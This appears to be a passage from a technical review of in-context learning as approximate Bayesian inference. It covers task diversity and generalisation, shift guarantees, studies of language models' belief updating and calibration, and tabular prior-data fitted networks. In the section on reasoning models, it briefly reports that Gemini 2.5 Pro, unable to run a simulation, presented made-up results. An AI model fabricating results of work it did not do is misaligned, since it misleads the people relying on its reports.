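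The earlier guarantee on log loss may explain why a network could learn the broader rule so easily. In ten dimensions, a cap of 120° covers about 94% of the sphere. A predictor whose prior covers the whole sphere therefore loses at most ln(1/0.94) = 0.06 nats over an entire prompt compared with one whose prior is restricted to the cap, so training hardly penalises the broader prior. A cap of 15° covers less than a millionth of the sphere, and restricting the prior to it could reduce the loss by up to 14 nats.

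This cannot be the whole explanation, because the change also came at about 120° in three dimensions, where the cap covers only 75% of the sphere and knowing about it could save 0.29 nats, almost five times as much. The angle did not depend on the number of layers either. Goddard and colleagues have no theory of why it is about 120°.

They also trained 480 networks on lists of 4 to 2,048 tasks from caps of different sizes. The networks fell into three groups. Those trained on few tasks learned only the tasks on the list. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow cap could also solve new tasks from that cap, but not tasks outside it. Only those trained on many tasks from a wide cap could solve tasks across the whole sphere. Training on many tasks was therefore not enough to generalize to the whole sphere if the tasks were too similar. A study that tested only new tasks from the same cap would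 not distinguish the second group from the third.

With few examples in the prompt, networks trained on a narrow cap did better inside it than ordinary least squares, because they had already learned roughly where the answer was. With long prompts, though, the network trained on the 15° cap did worse than least squares.

The change from narrow to general rules also occurred at about 135° in a classification task, and at about 60° or 135° when the tasks were small nonlinear networks, depending on how the researchers drew the networks' parameters. So 120° is not a general constant. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves, for a related linear problem whose tasks lie in low-dimensional subspaces, that the learned rule extends to regions with zero probability density in training if the subspaces are diverse enough. Experiments with the GPT-2 architecture showed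 the same effect. But the direction of the new tasks matters, since Goddard and colleagues cite work by Hill and others in which transformers failed on tasks at right angles to all their training tasks.

### What the theory guarantees for shifted tasks

These experiments show that a network can generalise beyond its training tasks but give no assurance that it will. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, prove a guarantee that covers some shifts. They measure the shift from the training distribution of tasks, π, to the test distribution, μ, by the chi-squared divergence:

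χ²(μ, π) = E_π[(μ/π)²] − 1

Here μ/π is the ratio of a task's frequency in testing to its frequency in training. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same. If testing uses only some of the training tasks, in their original proportions, and those tasks made up a fraction *p* of training, then the ratio for those tasks and χ² + 1 both equal 1/*p*.

If every true function and every prediction lies between −*R* and *R*, the network's average squared error on the test tasks, not counting the noise, is at most

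4*R*√[(χ² + 1)*E*] + 2*B*

where *E* is the amount by which the network's training-distribution risk exceeds that of exact Bayes, and *B* is the error of exact Bayes on the test tasks. The proof first splits the network's error into its gap from exact Bayes and the error of exact Bayes itself, which accounts for the factor of 2. Averaging the squared gap over test tasks is the same as averaging it over training tasks with weights μ/π. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this weighted average is at most the square root of E_π[(μ/π)²] times the square root of the average fourth power of the gap. Since the gap can never exceed 2*R*, the second square root is at most 2*R*√*E*.

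If the test tasks made up 1% of training, the first term is ten times as large as it would be without a shift, so *E* must be a hundred times smaller to compensate. For any fixed limit on the chi-squared divergence, a large enough network with enough training data can make the first term negligible, and the error is then essentially that of exact Bayes.

Ma and colleagues also prove that exact Bayes achieves the best possible error rates on their problems, even compared with methods that know the test distribution. The training tasks are functions of several degrees of smoothness, and smoother functions are easier to learn. For functions of *d* inputs with smoothness β, the error after *n* examples falls at the rate *n*^(−2β/(2β+*d*)), even though the network isn't told how smooth the function is. With one input, this is *n*^(−0.8) for a smoothness of 2 and about *n*^(−0.89) for a smoothness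 of 4.

For tasks with zero prior probability, the ratio μ/π divides by zero, so the chi-squared divergence is infinite and the first term of the guarantee places no limit on the error, however well the network has learned. The second term may not shrink with more examples either. In the example with slopes of −1 and +1, exact Bayes has a squared error of 0.25 on a slope of 0.5 no matter how many points it is given. Ma and colleagues state this restriction and list a shift to tasks outside the training support as a case where retraining the network on new data may still help.

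The guarantee therefore does not explain why the networks in Goddard and colleagues' experiments did well on tasks with zero prior probability. It does not predict failure on those tasks either, because an infinite upper bound is consistent with any error. In the experiments with finite lists, every new task has zero probability under the list but not under the broad distribution. The guarantee therefore applies to new tasks only if π is taken to be the broad distribution and the network has come close to exact Bayes for it.

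### Training on more extreme tasks

Someone who chooses the training distribution can also make unfamiliar tasks less improbable in the first place. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, study heavy-tailed distributions, which include extreme tasks more often than a normal distribution does. They prove that after *T* examples from a task θ, the posterior's average distance from that task is at most about

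*C* log(1/π(θ))/*T*

plus a term that depends little on the prior. The distance is a measure of how differently two tasks generate data, π(θ) is the prior density at the true task, and *C* is a constant. A lower density means that more examples are needed, but only in proportion to its logarithm. If the density is zero, the error does not vanish with more examples.

For a single slope, the table compares a normal distribution with variance 1 and a Student-*t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same variance. It gives log(1/π(θ)) in nats, so lower numbers mean faster learning.

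| True slope | Normal | Student-*t* |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| 6 | 18.9 | 7.7 |

The heavy-tailed prior greatly reduces the number of examples needed for a slope of 6, but it is slightly worse at slopes of 1 and 2, which are much more common if the slopes follow a normal distribution.

Azizian and Hasan found the same trade-off in trained transformers. They trained the models on regression tasks drawn from distributions with equal variance but different tails, then tested them on normally distributed tasks centred further and further from the training tasks. Training with the lightest tails gave the lowest error when the shift was small, while the heaviest tails did best when it was large. Networks trained to predict a randomly fluctuating quantity that tends to return to its average showed the same pattern under large shifts.

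Heavy tails also require more training tasks. A finite list contains few extreme tasks, and these vary greatly from one list to another, so a network has less reliable information about the tail. Another theorem by Azizian and Hasan gives weaker guarantees for heavier tails when the list is short. In their regression experiments, heavy tails no longer helped on distant tasks when there were few training tasks.

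## How coherent and calibrated are language models' updates?

Researchers could compute the exact posterior for small transformers because they chose the training tasks. They cannot do this for a language model trained on much of the internet, because nobody knows what prior over coins, patients or travellers its training text implies.

Suppose a language model sees 7 heads in 10 tosses and gives heads a 60% probability on the next toss. A Bayesian with a flat prior would give 67%. The model may have updated too little, but it may also have updated perfectly from a prior that favours nearly fair coins. A Beta(5,5) prior, which is equivalent to having already seen five heads and five tails, gives exactly 60%.

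### Testing coherence without knowing the prior

The martingale test described earlier avoids this problem because it checks only whether the expected next belief equals the present one, where a belief is a probability that the model states or implies. The Bayesian with the Beta(5,5) prior passes. Suppose instead that a language model's probability of heads moved from 60% to 70% after heads and to 50% after tails. The average, weighted by the model's own 60% and 40%, would be 62% rather than 60%. No prior over coins produces that result, so the fault must lie in the updating.

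The test applies only to data whose order carries no information, so a Bayesian who expected the share of heads to rise over time would fail it. Passing the test also doesn't guarantee good forecasts, since a forecaster who says 60% after every sequence would pass.

In 2024, Falck and colleagues ran the first systematic test of this kind on language models. They tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. The data were tosses of coins with biases of 30%, 50% and 70%, normally distributed numbers, and invented records of whether patients had a symptom and a disease. They gave a model some data, let it continue the sequence many times, and checked whether the average of the generated items changed as the sequence got longer. The martingale property implies that each item is as closely related to distant later items as to the next one, and they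 checked this too.

To decide how much change was too much, they ran the same procedure on a Bayesian with a flat prior. The choice of prior hardly matters after 50 tosses. Replacing the flat prior with Beta(1,11), which strongly favours one side of the coin, changed the acceptable range by only about 0.0001.

Most models passed when they were given 50 tosses and generated 25 more. The main exception was GPT-4, which failed for two of the three coins. The models failed more often when they generated 100 tosses. Every model tested with 100 numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 clearly failed, except GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated on the patient records.

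The failures on long continuations are weaker evidence than those on short ones, because small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of an error at each toss, 22% of its 25-toss continuations contain an error, but 63% of its 100-toss continuations do. Falck and colleagues acknowledge this and mostly rely on short continuations. Their results rule out exact Bayesian updating in these models on data whose order doesn't matter, but they don't show that the models' forecasts of the next observation are far from Bayesian.

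A forecaster who never updates would pass both checks, so Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly a model's uncertainty about a fair coin's bias shrank as it saw more tosses. It shrank more slowly than under Bayes' rule for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after few tosses. Mistral-7B and the larger GPT-3 were closer to Bayes' rule. All the data came from simple, familiar processes, so the study tests coherence but not behavior under misspecification.

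### Biased coins and short memories

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They tested small open models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3.1, Mistral, Phi and OLMoE families, measuring their priors with 50 wordings of a prompt such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model favoured heads. Models without instruction training generally kept giving heads a probability of about 60–80%, whatever bias the prompt stated.

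Examples had more effect, and three tosses improved the forecasts considerably, although some error remained even after 100. Size did not help, and in the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the largest model was often worse than smaller ones at using the examples. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update in a broadly Bayesian way and that most deviations come from poor priors.

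Gupta and colleagues also tested a coin whose bias changed from 75% heads to 25% after 50 of 100 tosses. A Bayesian who assumes a constant bias gives the old tosses full weight, and so still forecasts about 60% heads 20 tosses after the change. The language models adapted faster. Gupta and colleagues could match the models' forecasts by multiplying the running counts of heads and tails by a discount factor γ before adding each new toss, where γ = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating. They fitted γ = 0.88 to Llama-3.1-8B, which gives a forecast of about 29% heads 20 tosses after the change.

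Under this rule, the total weight of the evidence levels off at 1/(1 − γ) tosses, much as it does for the coarsened posterior. The table gives this limit for each fitted factor, and its last column gives the lasting standard deviation the forecast would have if the same factor were applied to a fair coin that never changed. For exact Bayes, the standard deviation after 100 tosses is 5 percentage points.

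| Model | Fitted γ | Weight of evidence (tosses) | Fluctuation (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 | 36 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 | 30 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 29 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 21 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 13 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 | 11 |

Gupta and colleagues call the discount slight, but it gives the models a memory of only one to eleven tosses. The fit is also hard to reconcile with their conclusion about priors. With a factor of 0.88, a prior keeps only 0.2% of its original weight after 50 tosses, so it cannot explain errors that remain by then. However, the factors come from sequences in which the coin changes midway, and the models may forget less when the coin stays the same.

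A martingale test would not detect this kind of forgetting. Suppose the running counts are 12 heads and 8 tails, and γ is 0.5. The forecast moves from 60% to 7/11 after heads or 6/11 after tails, and the average of these, weighted by the forecast probabilities of heads and tails, is still 60%. Yet the forecaster is not updating like a Bayesian with a prior over coins, because its forecast depends on the order of the flips. Starting from counts of one and one, heads then tails gives a forecast of 37.5%, while tails then heads gives 62.5%. Exact Bayes gives 50% in both cases.

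A model could therefore pass Falck and colleagues' main checks and still forget most of what it has seen. Their check on how quickly uncertainty shrinks could reveal the forgetting. They found slow shrinkage in Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, which forgetting would produce, though other faults might too. Gupta and colleagues' design can measure forgetting directly, but only by assuming a formula for how the model updates.

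### Learning what a traveller wants

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) used a task closer to ordinary use than questions about coins. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, then finds out which flight the user chose. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the user has one of 624 possible sets of preferences. The table shows how often each assistant picked the right flight from new options. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

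| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Exact Bayesian | 58% | 81% |

Most of the models barely improved after the first round, and neither 30 rounds of interaction nor a request to reason step by step made a meaningful difference. Flat accuracy alone does not prove that the models update incorrectly, because a Bayesian who was certain that everyone wants the cheapest flight would never learn otherwise. Untrained models do often default to that assumption, according to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*.

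Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned the three smallest models on example conversations. In one version, the assistant in the examples always recommended the right flight. In the other, it made the exact Bayesian's recommendations, which were often wrong in early rounds. Training on the Bayesian's recommendations raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy after five rounds to 76%, compared with 61% for training on the right answers. The figures were 75% and 62% for Llama 3 8B, and 68% and 53% for Qwen 2.5 7B. This is probably because the right answer often depends on preferences the user has not yet revealed, whereas the Bayesian's guess depends only on the evidence so far.

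The skill carried over to other tasks. After learning from the Bayesian model's flight recommendations, Gemma chose the right hotel 66% of the time, up from 37%, and the right product in a shopping task 73% of the time, up from 54%.

In October 2026, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues examined these fine-tuned models more closely in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. The Gemma 2 9B model trained on the Bayesian's recommendations matched them 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on right answers. Changing the order of the evidence made no significant difference to either. When the first model disagreed with the Bayesian, it usually picked the Bayesian's second choice rather than the third. It was still too decisive, putting more probability on its top-ranked flight than the Bayesian did.

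Tsvilodub and colleagues also replaced some of the user's choices with random ones. One random choice had no significant effect, but three reduced the models' agreement with the Bayesian. Because the study measured agreement and not accuracy, we cannot tell whether the models' departures from Bayes helped or hurt.

### Newer models that reason first

Most of the models above answer immediately. Newer ones can write out intermediate reasoning first, which greatly improves their arithmetic with probabilities. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested this in October with invented protein-classification problems. Each problem had eight possible classes and six available experiments. The prompt stated the prior and the probability of every result, so each problem had a single correct posterior.

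Without reasoning, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and the older Phi-4 and Qwen 2.5 32B were all far from the correct posterior after a few experiments. They ended up assigning the right class at least 30 percentage points less probability than an exact Bayesian that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 came very close to the correct posterior, and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 matched the exact Bayesian's performance.

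A harder version had no exact formula and required simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but had no way to run a simulation, and it reported made-up results. When Filbry and colleagues let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and again matched the exact Bayesian.

They also looked for simpler kinds of incoherence. If someone gives two mutually exclusive events probabilities of 60% and 50%, a bookmaker can sell them a bet on each, which pays 1 if the event happens, for a total of 1.10. At most one bet can pay out, so the buyer is sure to lose money. A set of bets like this is called a Dutch book. When the researchers asked for related probabilities in separate chats, more than half the sets of answers allowed a Dutch book for almost every model and type of inconsistency. When they asked for all the probabilities in one chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set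 in 30 for Gemma 4. A model can therefore be coherent within a conversation without having one fixed set of probabilities that it uses in every conversation.

### When reasoning entrenches a belief

Reasoning helps when the prompt supplies the probabilities and the model only has to combine them. It can do harm when the model has to come up with the arguments itself. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measured how a model's stated belief changes as it reasons about a question. Under the martingale property, nobody should be able to predict the direction of the change from the initial belief. He and colleagues fitted the line

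change in belief = *M* × initial belief + constant

across many questions and called the slope *M* the Martingale Score. A positive slope means that high initial beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which they call belief entrenchment. If two questions start at 25% and 75%, a slope of 0.10 widens the gap by an average of 5 percentage points at each reasoning step.

The tests covered GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models, each with three system prompts. The questions asked for forecasts of real events, opinions on contested statements from an online forum, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and question type. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.10 for contested statements and 0.09 for papers. A prompt that asked for critical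 thinking barely changed the average.

GPT-4o read the reasoning and assigned the belief scores, so its scoring errors could have affected the slopes. Random errors in the initial score cannot explain the positive slopes, because an initial score that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one, which would push the slope down. A systematic error could explain them, for instance if GPT-4o scored tentative early wording too close to 50%. However, its scores correlated well with those of two human raters, at 0.88 and 0.72.

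For forecasts of real events, steeper slopes went with worse Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The fitted trend was slightly better than 0.25 at a slope of zero and worse than 0.25 at a slope of 0.04. He and colleagues found no such link for paper decisions, which they attribute to noise in the decisions themselves. No new evidence arrived while the models were reasoning, so the study does not show how they would respond to facts that contradicted their initial beliefs.

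Making a model more coherent does not always improve its calibration, the match between its stated confidence and how often it is correct. In *From Drift to Coherence* (June 2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with their earlier answers kept in context. On average, the probabilities of the options shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Fine-tuning the models to make their early probabilities match their later ones greatly reduced the shift.

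This training had mixed effects on calibration. On a common-sense test, the average gap between Llama's confidence and its accuracy was 10.7 percentage points when it answered directly, and 6.7 points after fine-tuning with five of its own sample answers in the prompt. On a science test, the gap was 12.5 points when it answered directly, but 19.4 points after fine-tuning with one sample answer in the prompt.

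### The order of the evidence

Language models often respond to the order of evidence even when the order carries no information. *Elicitation Matters* (May 2026) directly compares a language model with a Gaussian process. The Gaussian process reached the same final state whatever order the observations came in, but the language model could end up with different estimates from the same observations.

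The order of evidence can have serious consequences in medicine. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (September 2026) gave several models, including Qwen3-8B, the same clinical evidence in different orders. Reordering changed 29% to 53% of the final outcomes, depending on the model. Some outcomes changed because a model gave its diagnosis before seeing all the evidence. In the pairs of cases where models other than Qwen3-8B saw all the reordered evidence, their probabilities were similar, but 6% to 21% of the final outcomes still differed.

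Order had much less effect on recent frontier models in an October 2026 test of how strongly they respond to scientific evidence. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), showing a piece of evidence first instead of later had an effect of 0.26 decibans for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.55 for Claude Opus 5. Ten decibans multiply the odds by ten, so these effects would shift a belief of 50% by about 1.5 and 3 percentage points. The test used only four pieces of evidence at a time, so it provides little information about long conversations.

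Language models' updates seem to become less coherent as an interaction goes on. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) introduced the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, which is the correlation between a model's actual changes in belief and those that Bayes' rule would require given the model's other stated probabilities. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied a version of it to games with hidden information. As the games went on, the coefficient fell and the changes in belief became smaller. The falling correlation is incompatible with Bayes' rule, but smaller changes alone would not be, since later evidence often matters less.

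### Does confidence keep pace with accuracy?

Extra text in the prompt can raise a model's confidence even when the reasoning stays the same. *Reasoning Shift* (April 2026) compared confidence ratings of identical partial solutions with and without additional context, and the ratings were higher on average when the context was included.

A language model's confidence can rise or fall as context accumulates, so the direction of the change is a poor guide to whether the model is learning. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (November 2026) tested how well models predict what a person will "like" next from up to 72 earlier interactions. For an off-the-shelf model with 8 billion parameters, accuracy rose with the length of the history (a correlation of 0.50) while confidence fell (−0.64). After fine-tuning, both rose with the length of the history.

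Overconfidence is still the more common finding. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites work by Sun and others in which every model's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 20 to 60 percentage points. It also cites a finding by Lacombe and others that longer reasoning made calibration worse. This need not conflict with the protein results, because there the prompt contained everything needed for the answer. When a model lacks the relevant information, more reasoning cannot supply it but may make the answer sound better supported.

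Training can reduce the problem. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) fine-tuned four models on medical diagnosis and questions that require combining several facts. They trained the models to match their confidence to their accuracy given a particular set of evidence. The Brier score fell by up to 60%, and confidence came to depend on which evidence was present as well as how much.

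### When none of the hypotheses is true

Nearly all these studies test coherence, calibration or accuracy on problems where a correct answer is among the possibilities. Misspecification is harder to test in a language model than in a small transformer, because we don't know the language model's prior and so don't know its model class. A coin whose bias changes is outside the class of constant coins, but training text contains many sequences that change partway through. The models Gupta and colleagues studied may have adapted quickly because their implicit prior allows for such changes. If so, the changing coin was not a misspecified problem for them.

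The best evidence on misspecification comes from the flight task. Qiu and colleagues had 500 people choose flights in place of the simulated users. The exact Bayesian model assumed that every choice faithfully reflects fixed preferences and that all sets of preferences are equally common. Neither assumption held, since people sometimes chose flights that conflicted with their stated preferences, and many liked cheap flights. The Bayesian model was much less accurate than with simulated users, and the language models that had learned from it outperformed it.

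Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the language models' greater robustness to noise. The exact Bayesian model weights each set of preferences by its compatibility with the user's choices, so one careless choice can count decisively against the right set. A model that imitates it imperfectly may recover more easily. But the language models also had a better prior, because even before fine-tuning they predicted people's choices well after a single interaction and did not improve after that. The experiment does not show how much of the result comes from weaker updating and how much from the better prior.

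Filbry and colleagues' protein problems would allow a cleaner test. The names and attributes were new to the models, but the true class was always among the eight in the prompt, and the stated probabilities were correct. If the results came from a ninth class that the prompt left out, the exact posterior would usually concentrate on whichever of the eight fitted best. A language model might do the same, or it might point out that none of the eight fits.

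## What happens when simulation-trained predictors meet real data?

Nobody knows a language model's prior, but two other families of network have a known prior because their designers wrote the program that generates the training data. People then use these networks on real data, which didn't come from that program. The first family, prior-data fitted networks (PFNs) for tables, predicts a missing entry from the other rows. The second, networks for neural posterior estimation, infers the hidden parameters of a scientific simulator, such as the infection rate in a model of an epidemic.

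### Five sources of error on a real table

TabPFN and TabICL are PFNs for tables. A user supplies rows with known labels, such as customers who did or did not leave a bank, and the network predicts the labels of new rows in a single pass. It is trained mainly on synthetic datasets. To make each one, a program draws a random system of causes and effects, passes noise through it, and uses some of the resulting variables as columns and one as the label.

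In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) split the error of such a network on real data into five terms. They compare the network with an oracle that knows the true label probabilities for every dataset. The network's average extra log loss is

coverage + λ × (amortisation + context + transport) + (1 − λ) × off-support

Here λ is the share of real datasets that the training prior could have produced. The rest either have a task outside the model class or have more rows than any training dataset.

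The three terms in the first bracket concern the possible datasets. Context error is the extra loss exact Bayes has on data from the training prior because a finite table leaves some doubt about the task. Amortisation error is the network's extra loss over exact Bayes on the same data. Transport error arises because real data contain the possible tasks in different proportions from the training data. It is positive if tasks on which the network does badly are more common in real use, and zero if the network does equally well on all possible tasks.

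For the impossible datasets, coverage error is the KL divergence from the true process to the closest task in the model class, averaged over all real datasets. It compares only how the labels depend on the columns, so unusual columns alone do not increase it. Off-support error is the network's loss on the impossible datasets minus that closest task's loss.

An example with invented numbers shows how the terms combine. Suppose the training prior produces easy and hard tasks equally often. On easy tasks, exact Bayes has an extra loss of 0.01 nats and the network has 0.02. On hard tasks, exact Bayes has 0.07 and the network has 0.10. Of the real datasets, 20% are easy, 60% are hard and 20% are impossible under the prior. On the impossible ones, the closest task the prior allows has an extra loss of 0.30 and the network has 0.25.

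| Term | Calculation | Value (nats) | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Context | Average of 0.01 and 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.032 |
| Amortisation | Average of 0.02 and 0.10, minus 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.016 |
| Transport | 0.08 on the possible real datasets, minus 0.06 in training | 0.02 | 0.016 |
| Coverage | 20% of 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.060 |
| Off-support | 0.25 minus 0.30 | −0.05 | −0.010 |
| Total | | | 0.114 |

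Training directly targets only the amortisation error. If the network matched exact Bayes on every possible task, the transport error would also fall slightly, to 0.015, and the total would be 0.094. Larger tables would reduce the context error, and a broader prior could reduce the coverage error. Training on the old prior does not control the off-support error.

The off-support error can be negative because its benchmark is a single task, which the network may beat. Hülskamp and colleagues interpret a negative value as generalisation beyond the prior, like that of the regression networks trained on many diverse tasks. But exact Bayes can also produce a negative value by averaging over familiar tasks. In the earlier example of a fair coin and a bag of 30% and 60% coins, the forecast before the first toss loses 0.015 nats less than the closest task, the 60% coin, so its off-support error is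 −0.015. Nobody has yet measured the coverage, transport and off-support errors of a working PFN.

### How closely the networks follow exact Bayes

Measuring amortisation error requires the exact posterior, but the priors behind TabPFN and TabICL are too complicated to compute it from. Hülskamp and colleagues therefore kept TabICL's method of generating columns but replaced the rule for the labels with a small neural network with random weights. They trained TabICL networks from scratch on this simpler prior, and on a version with normally distributed columns. As a reference for each test task, they pooled 24 long runs of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that draws samples from the exact posterior if run for long enough.

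On data from the training prior, the network's average loss was very close to the reference's for tables of 4 to 4,096 labelled rows. The remaining error came from a few inputs, mostly near the boundary between the two labels. With 1,024 rows or more, a tenth of the inputs accounted for over 80% of the divergence from the reference.

Average calibration did not reveal these errors. With 64 rows or more, the network was almost perfectly calibrated overall, yet more than a third of its forecasts on tables with 4,096 rows fell outside the range of all 24 MCMC runs. For a network trained on fewer large tables, the share was two thirds. On large tables, the first network also pulled confident forecasts towards 50%, making it underconfident relative to Bayes.

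Hülskamp and colleagues then multiplied every input column by 1.5, 2 or 3, while drawing the rule for the labels from the same prior as before. The exact posterior is still the right answer because the model is true and only the inputs are rare, so the test isolates the network's own error. With 64 rows or more, the gap between the network and the reference grew as the multiplier increased. This result is consistent with the earlier argument that training barely constrains forecasts for data it rarely includes.

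### When separately trained networks disagree

The full priors have no reference to compare against, but some of the amortisation error is still visible. If two networks trained on the same prior give different forecasts, at least one of them has departed from exact Bayes. Hülskamp and colleagues trained small TabICL networks that differed only in their random starting weights and their draws of training data. Beyond about 10,000 training datasets, adding more reduced the share of real test rows on which two networks predicted different labels only from 9.1% to 7.6%, while the average loss on synthetic data kept falling towards its minimum at about the rate expected from theory. Increasing the networks' size from 1.5 million to 9 million parameters reduced the disagreement from 7.5% to 5.9%. The disagreement probably persists, again, because the inputs on which the networks disagree are rare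 under the prior.

Disagreement was greater on datasets outside the prior's range. Among full-size networks, the median disagreement rate was 1.0% on 30 real datasets within that range and 2.2% on 38 outside it. Most of the 38 had too many columns, rows or classes, while some had test rows from later dates or different groups. The difference in rates could be due to chance (*p* = 0.06), but a finer measure that uses the forecast probabilities was about four times as high on the second group (*p* ≈ 0.0001). The two groups also differ in subject and size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of leaving the prior's range.

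Averaging the networks' forecasts removes some of this error. Suppose two networks forecast 90% and 50% for an event whose true probability is 90%. Their excess losses are 0 and 0.368 nats, an average of 0.184, but the averaged forecast of 70% has an excess loss of only 0.116. The averaged forecast's loss is never higher than the networks' average loss, and it is lower whenever they disagree. This holds for any true probability, so it also holds for tasks outside the model class. The averaged forecast can still do worse than the best network, as it does in this example.

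Hülskamp and colleagues tested this with an ensemble of eight full-size TabICL networks, each trained for about a quarter of the usual number of steps. On the TabArena benchmark, the ensemble did better than its average member on all 38 classification datasets and all 13 regression datasets, and better than its best member on 27 of the classification datasets. The gains were small. On another collection of 170 classification datasets, the ensemble improved the average log probability of the correct label by 0.8%, and this gain did not change as the networks were trained for longer. Four networks provided about 85% of the benefit of eight.

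If every network in an ensemble makes the same error on an unfamiliar table, their agreement will not reveal the error and averaging their predictions will not remove it. The small gain from averaging therefore does not bound the coverage error.

### Why more rows may not remove the bias

Under suitable conditions on the prior, exact Bayesian updating converges on the best-fitting task as rows accumulate. That result does not apply to a network given a table with more rows than any it saw in training. In *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Nagler (2023) instead treats the trained network as a fixed formula that turns a table into a forecast. He studies its variance, which is how much the forecast changes between tables from the same source, and its bias, which is the error that remains after averaging the forecasts over many such tables.

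The variance vanishes if replacing one row changes the forecast by an amount that shrinks faster than 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of rows. Nagler proves that a one-layer transformer meets this condition whatever its weights, because attention averages over the rows. To remove the bias across a wide range of processes, the network also needs what Nagler calls locality, meaning that in large tables its forecast depends only on rows close to the one whose label it is predicting.

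A forecaster that averages the labels of all rows within a fixed distance can stay biased however many rows it has. Suppose a table has one column *x*, spread evenly, and the probability of label 1 is *x*². At *x* = 0.5 the true probability is 25%, but a forecaster that uses every row within 0.3 of that point approaches 28% as the table grows. Halving the distance reduces the bias from 3 percentage points to 0.75. To remove the bias, the forecaster has to keep narrowing the window as the table grows.

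Attention gives more weight to similar rows, but dissimilar rows always have some influence. The bias may still fall over the range of table sizes in the training data, since training adjusts the weights for those sizes. Nagler found this pattern in the original TabPFN, which had trained on tables of up to about 1,000 rows. On simulated tables with five columns, the variance fell in proportion to 1/*n* throughout, but the bias stopped falling at around 1,000 rows. When Nagler gave the model only the rows nearest to each new row (60 out of 10,000, for example), the bias continued to fall, though the variance was slightly higher.

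Beyond about 1,000 rows, TabPFN's forecasts from different tables became more alike but, on average, no closer to the truth. Later networks train on larger tables, which should raise this limit. Hülskamp and colleagues' last two training stages used tables of up to 10,240 and 60,000 rows. These stages improved the average network's log predictive score by 6.0% on real datasets with more than 10,240 rows, although some of that gain may come from longer training.

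### Inferring the parameters of a simulator

Scientists use neural posterior estimation to infer a simulator's parameters from data, because many simulators are easy to run but have no usable formula for the likelihood. They draw parameters θ from a prior, run the simulator to produce data, and often reduce the data to a few summaries *s*, such as the size of an outbreak and the date of its peak. They repeat this many thousands of times and train a network to output a distribution *q*(θ|*s*) by minimizing −log *q*(θ|*s*). By the same argument as for predicting the next item, the best possible network returns the exact posterior given the summaries.

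The two families have begun to merge. In *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation*, Pickens, Gohel and Satya (2026) used TabPFN to summarise simulator output for a second network that estimates the posterior. They compared this with an earlier method that obtains the posterior directly from TabPFN. The earlier method was the most accurate of three methods on 11 of 17 benchmark problems.

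A false simulator affects an exact sampler and a trained network differently. Suppose a simulator draws 100 measurements from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1, and we summarize each dataset by its average and standard deviation. The real measurements have a standard deviation of 3. Exact Bayes still gives the posterior for the mean that the false model implies. As in the earlier examples with a wrong variance, that posterior ignores the measured standard deviation, and here it is a third of the right width.

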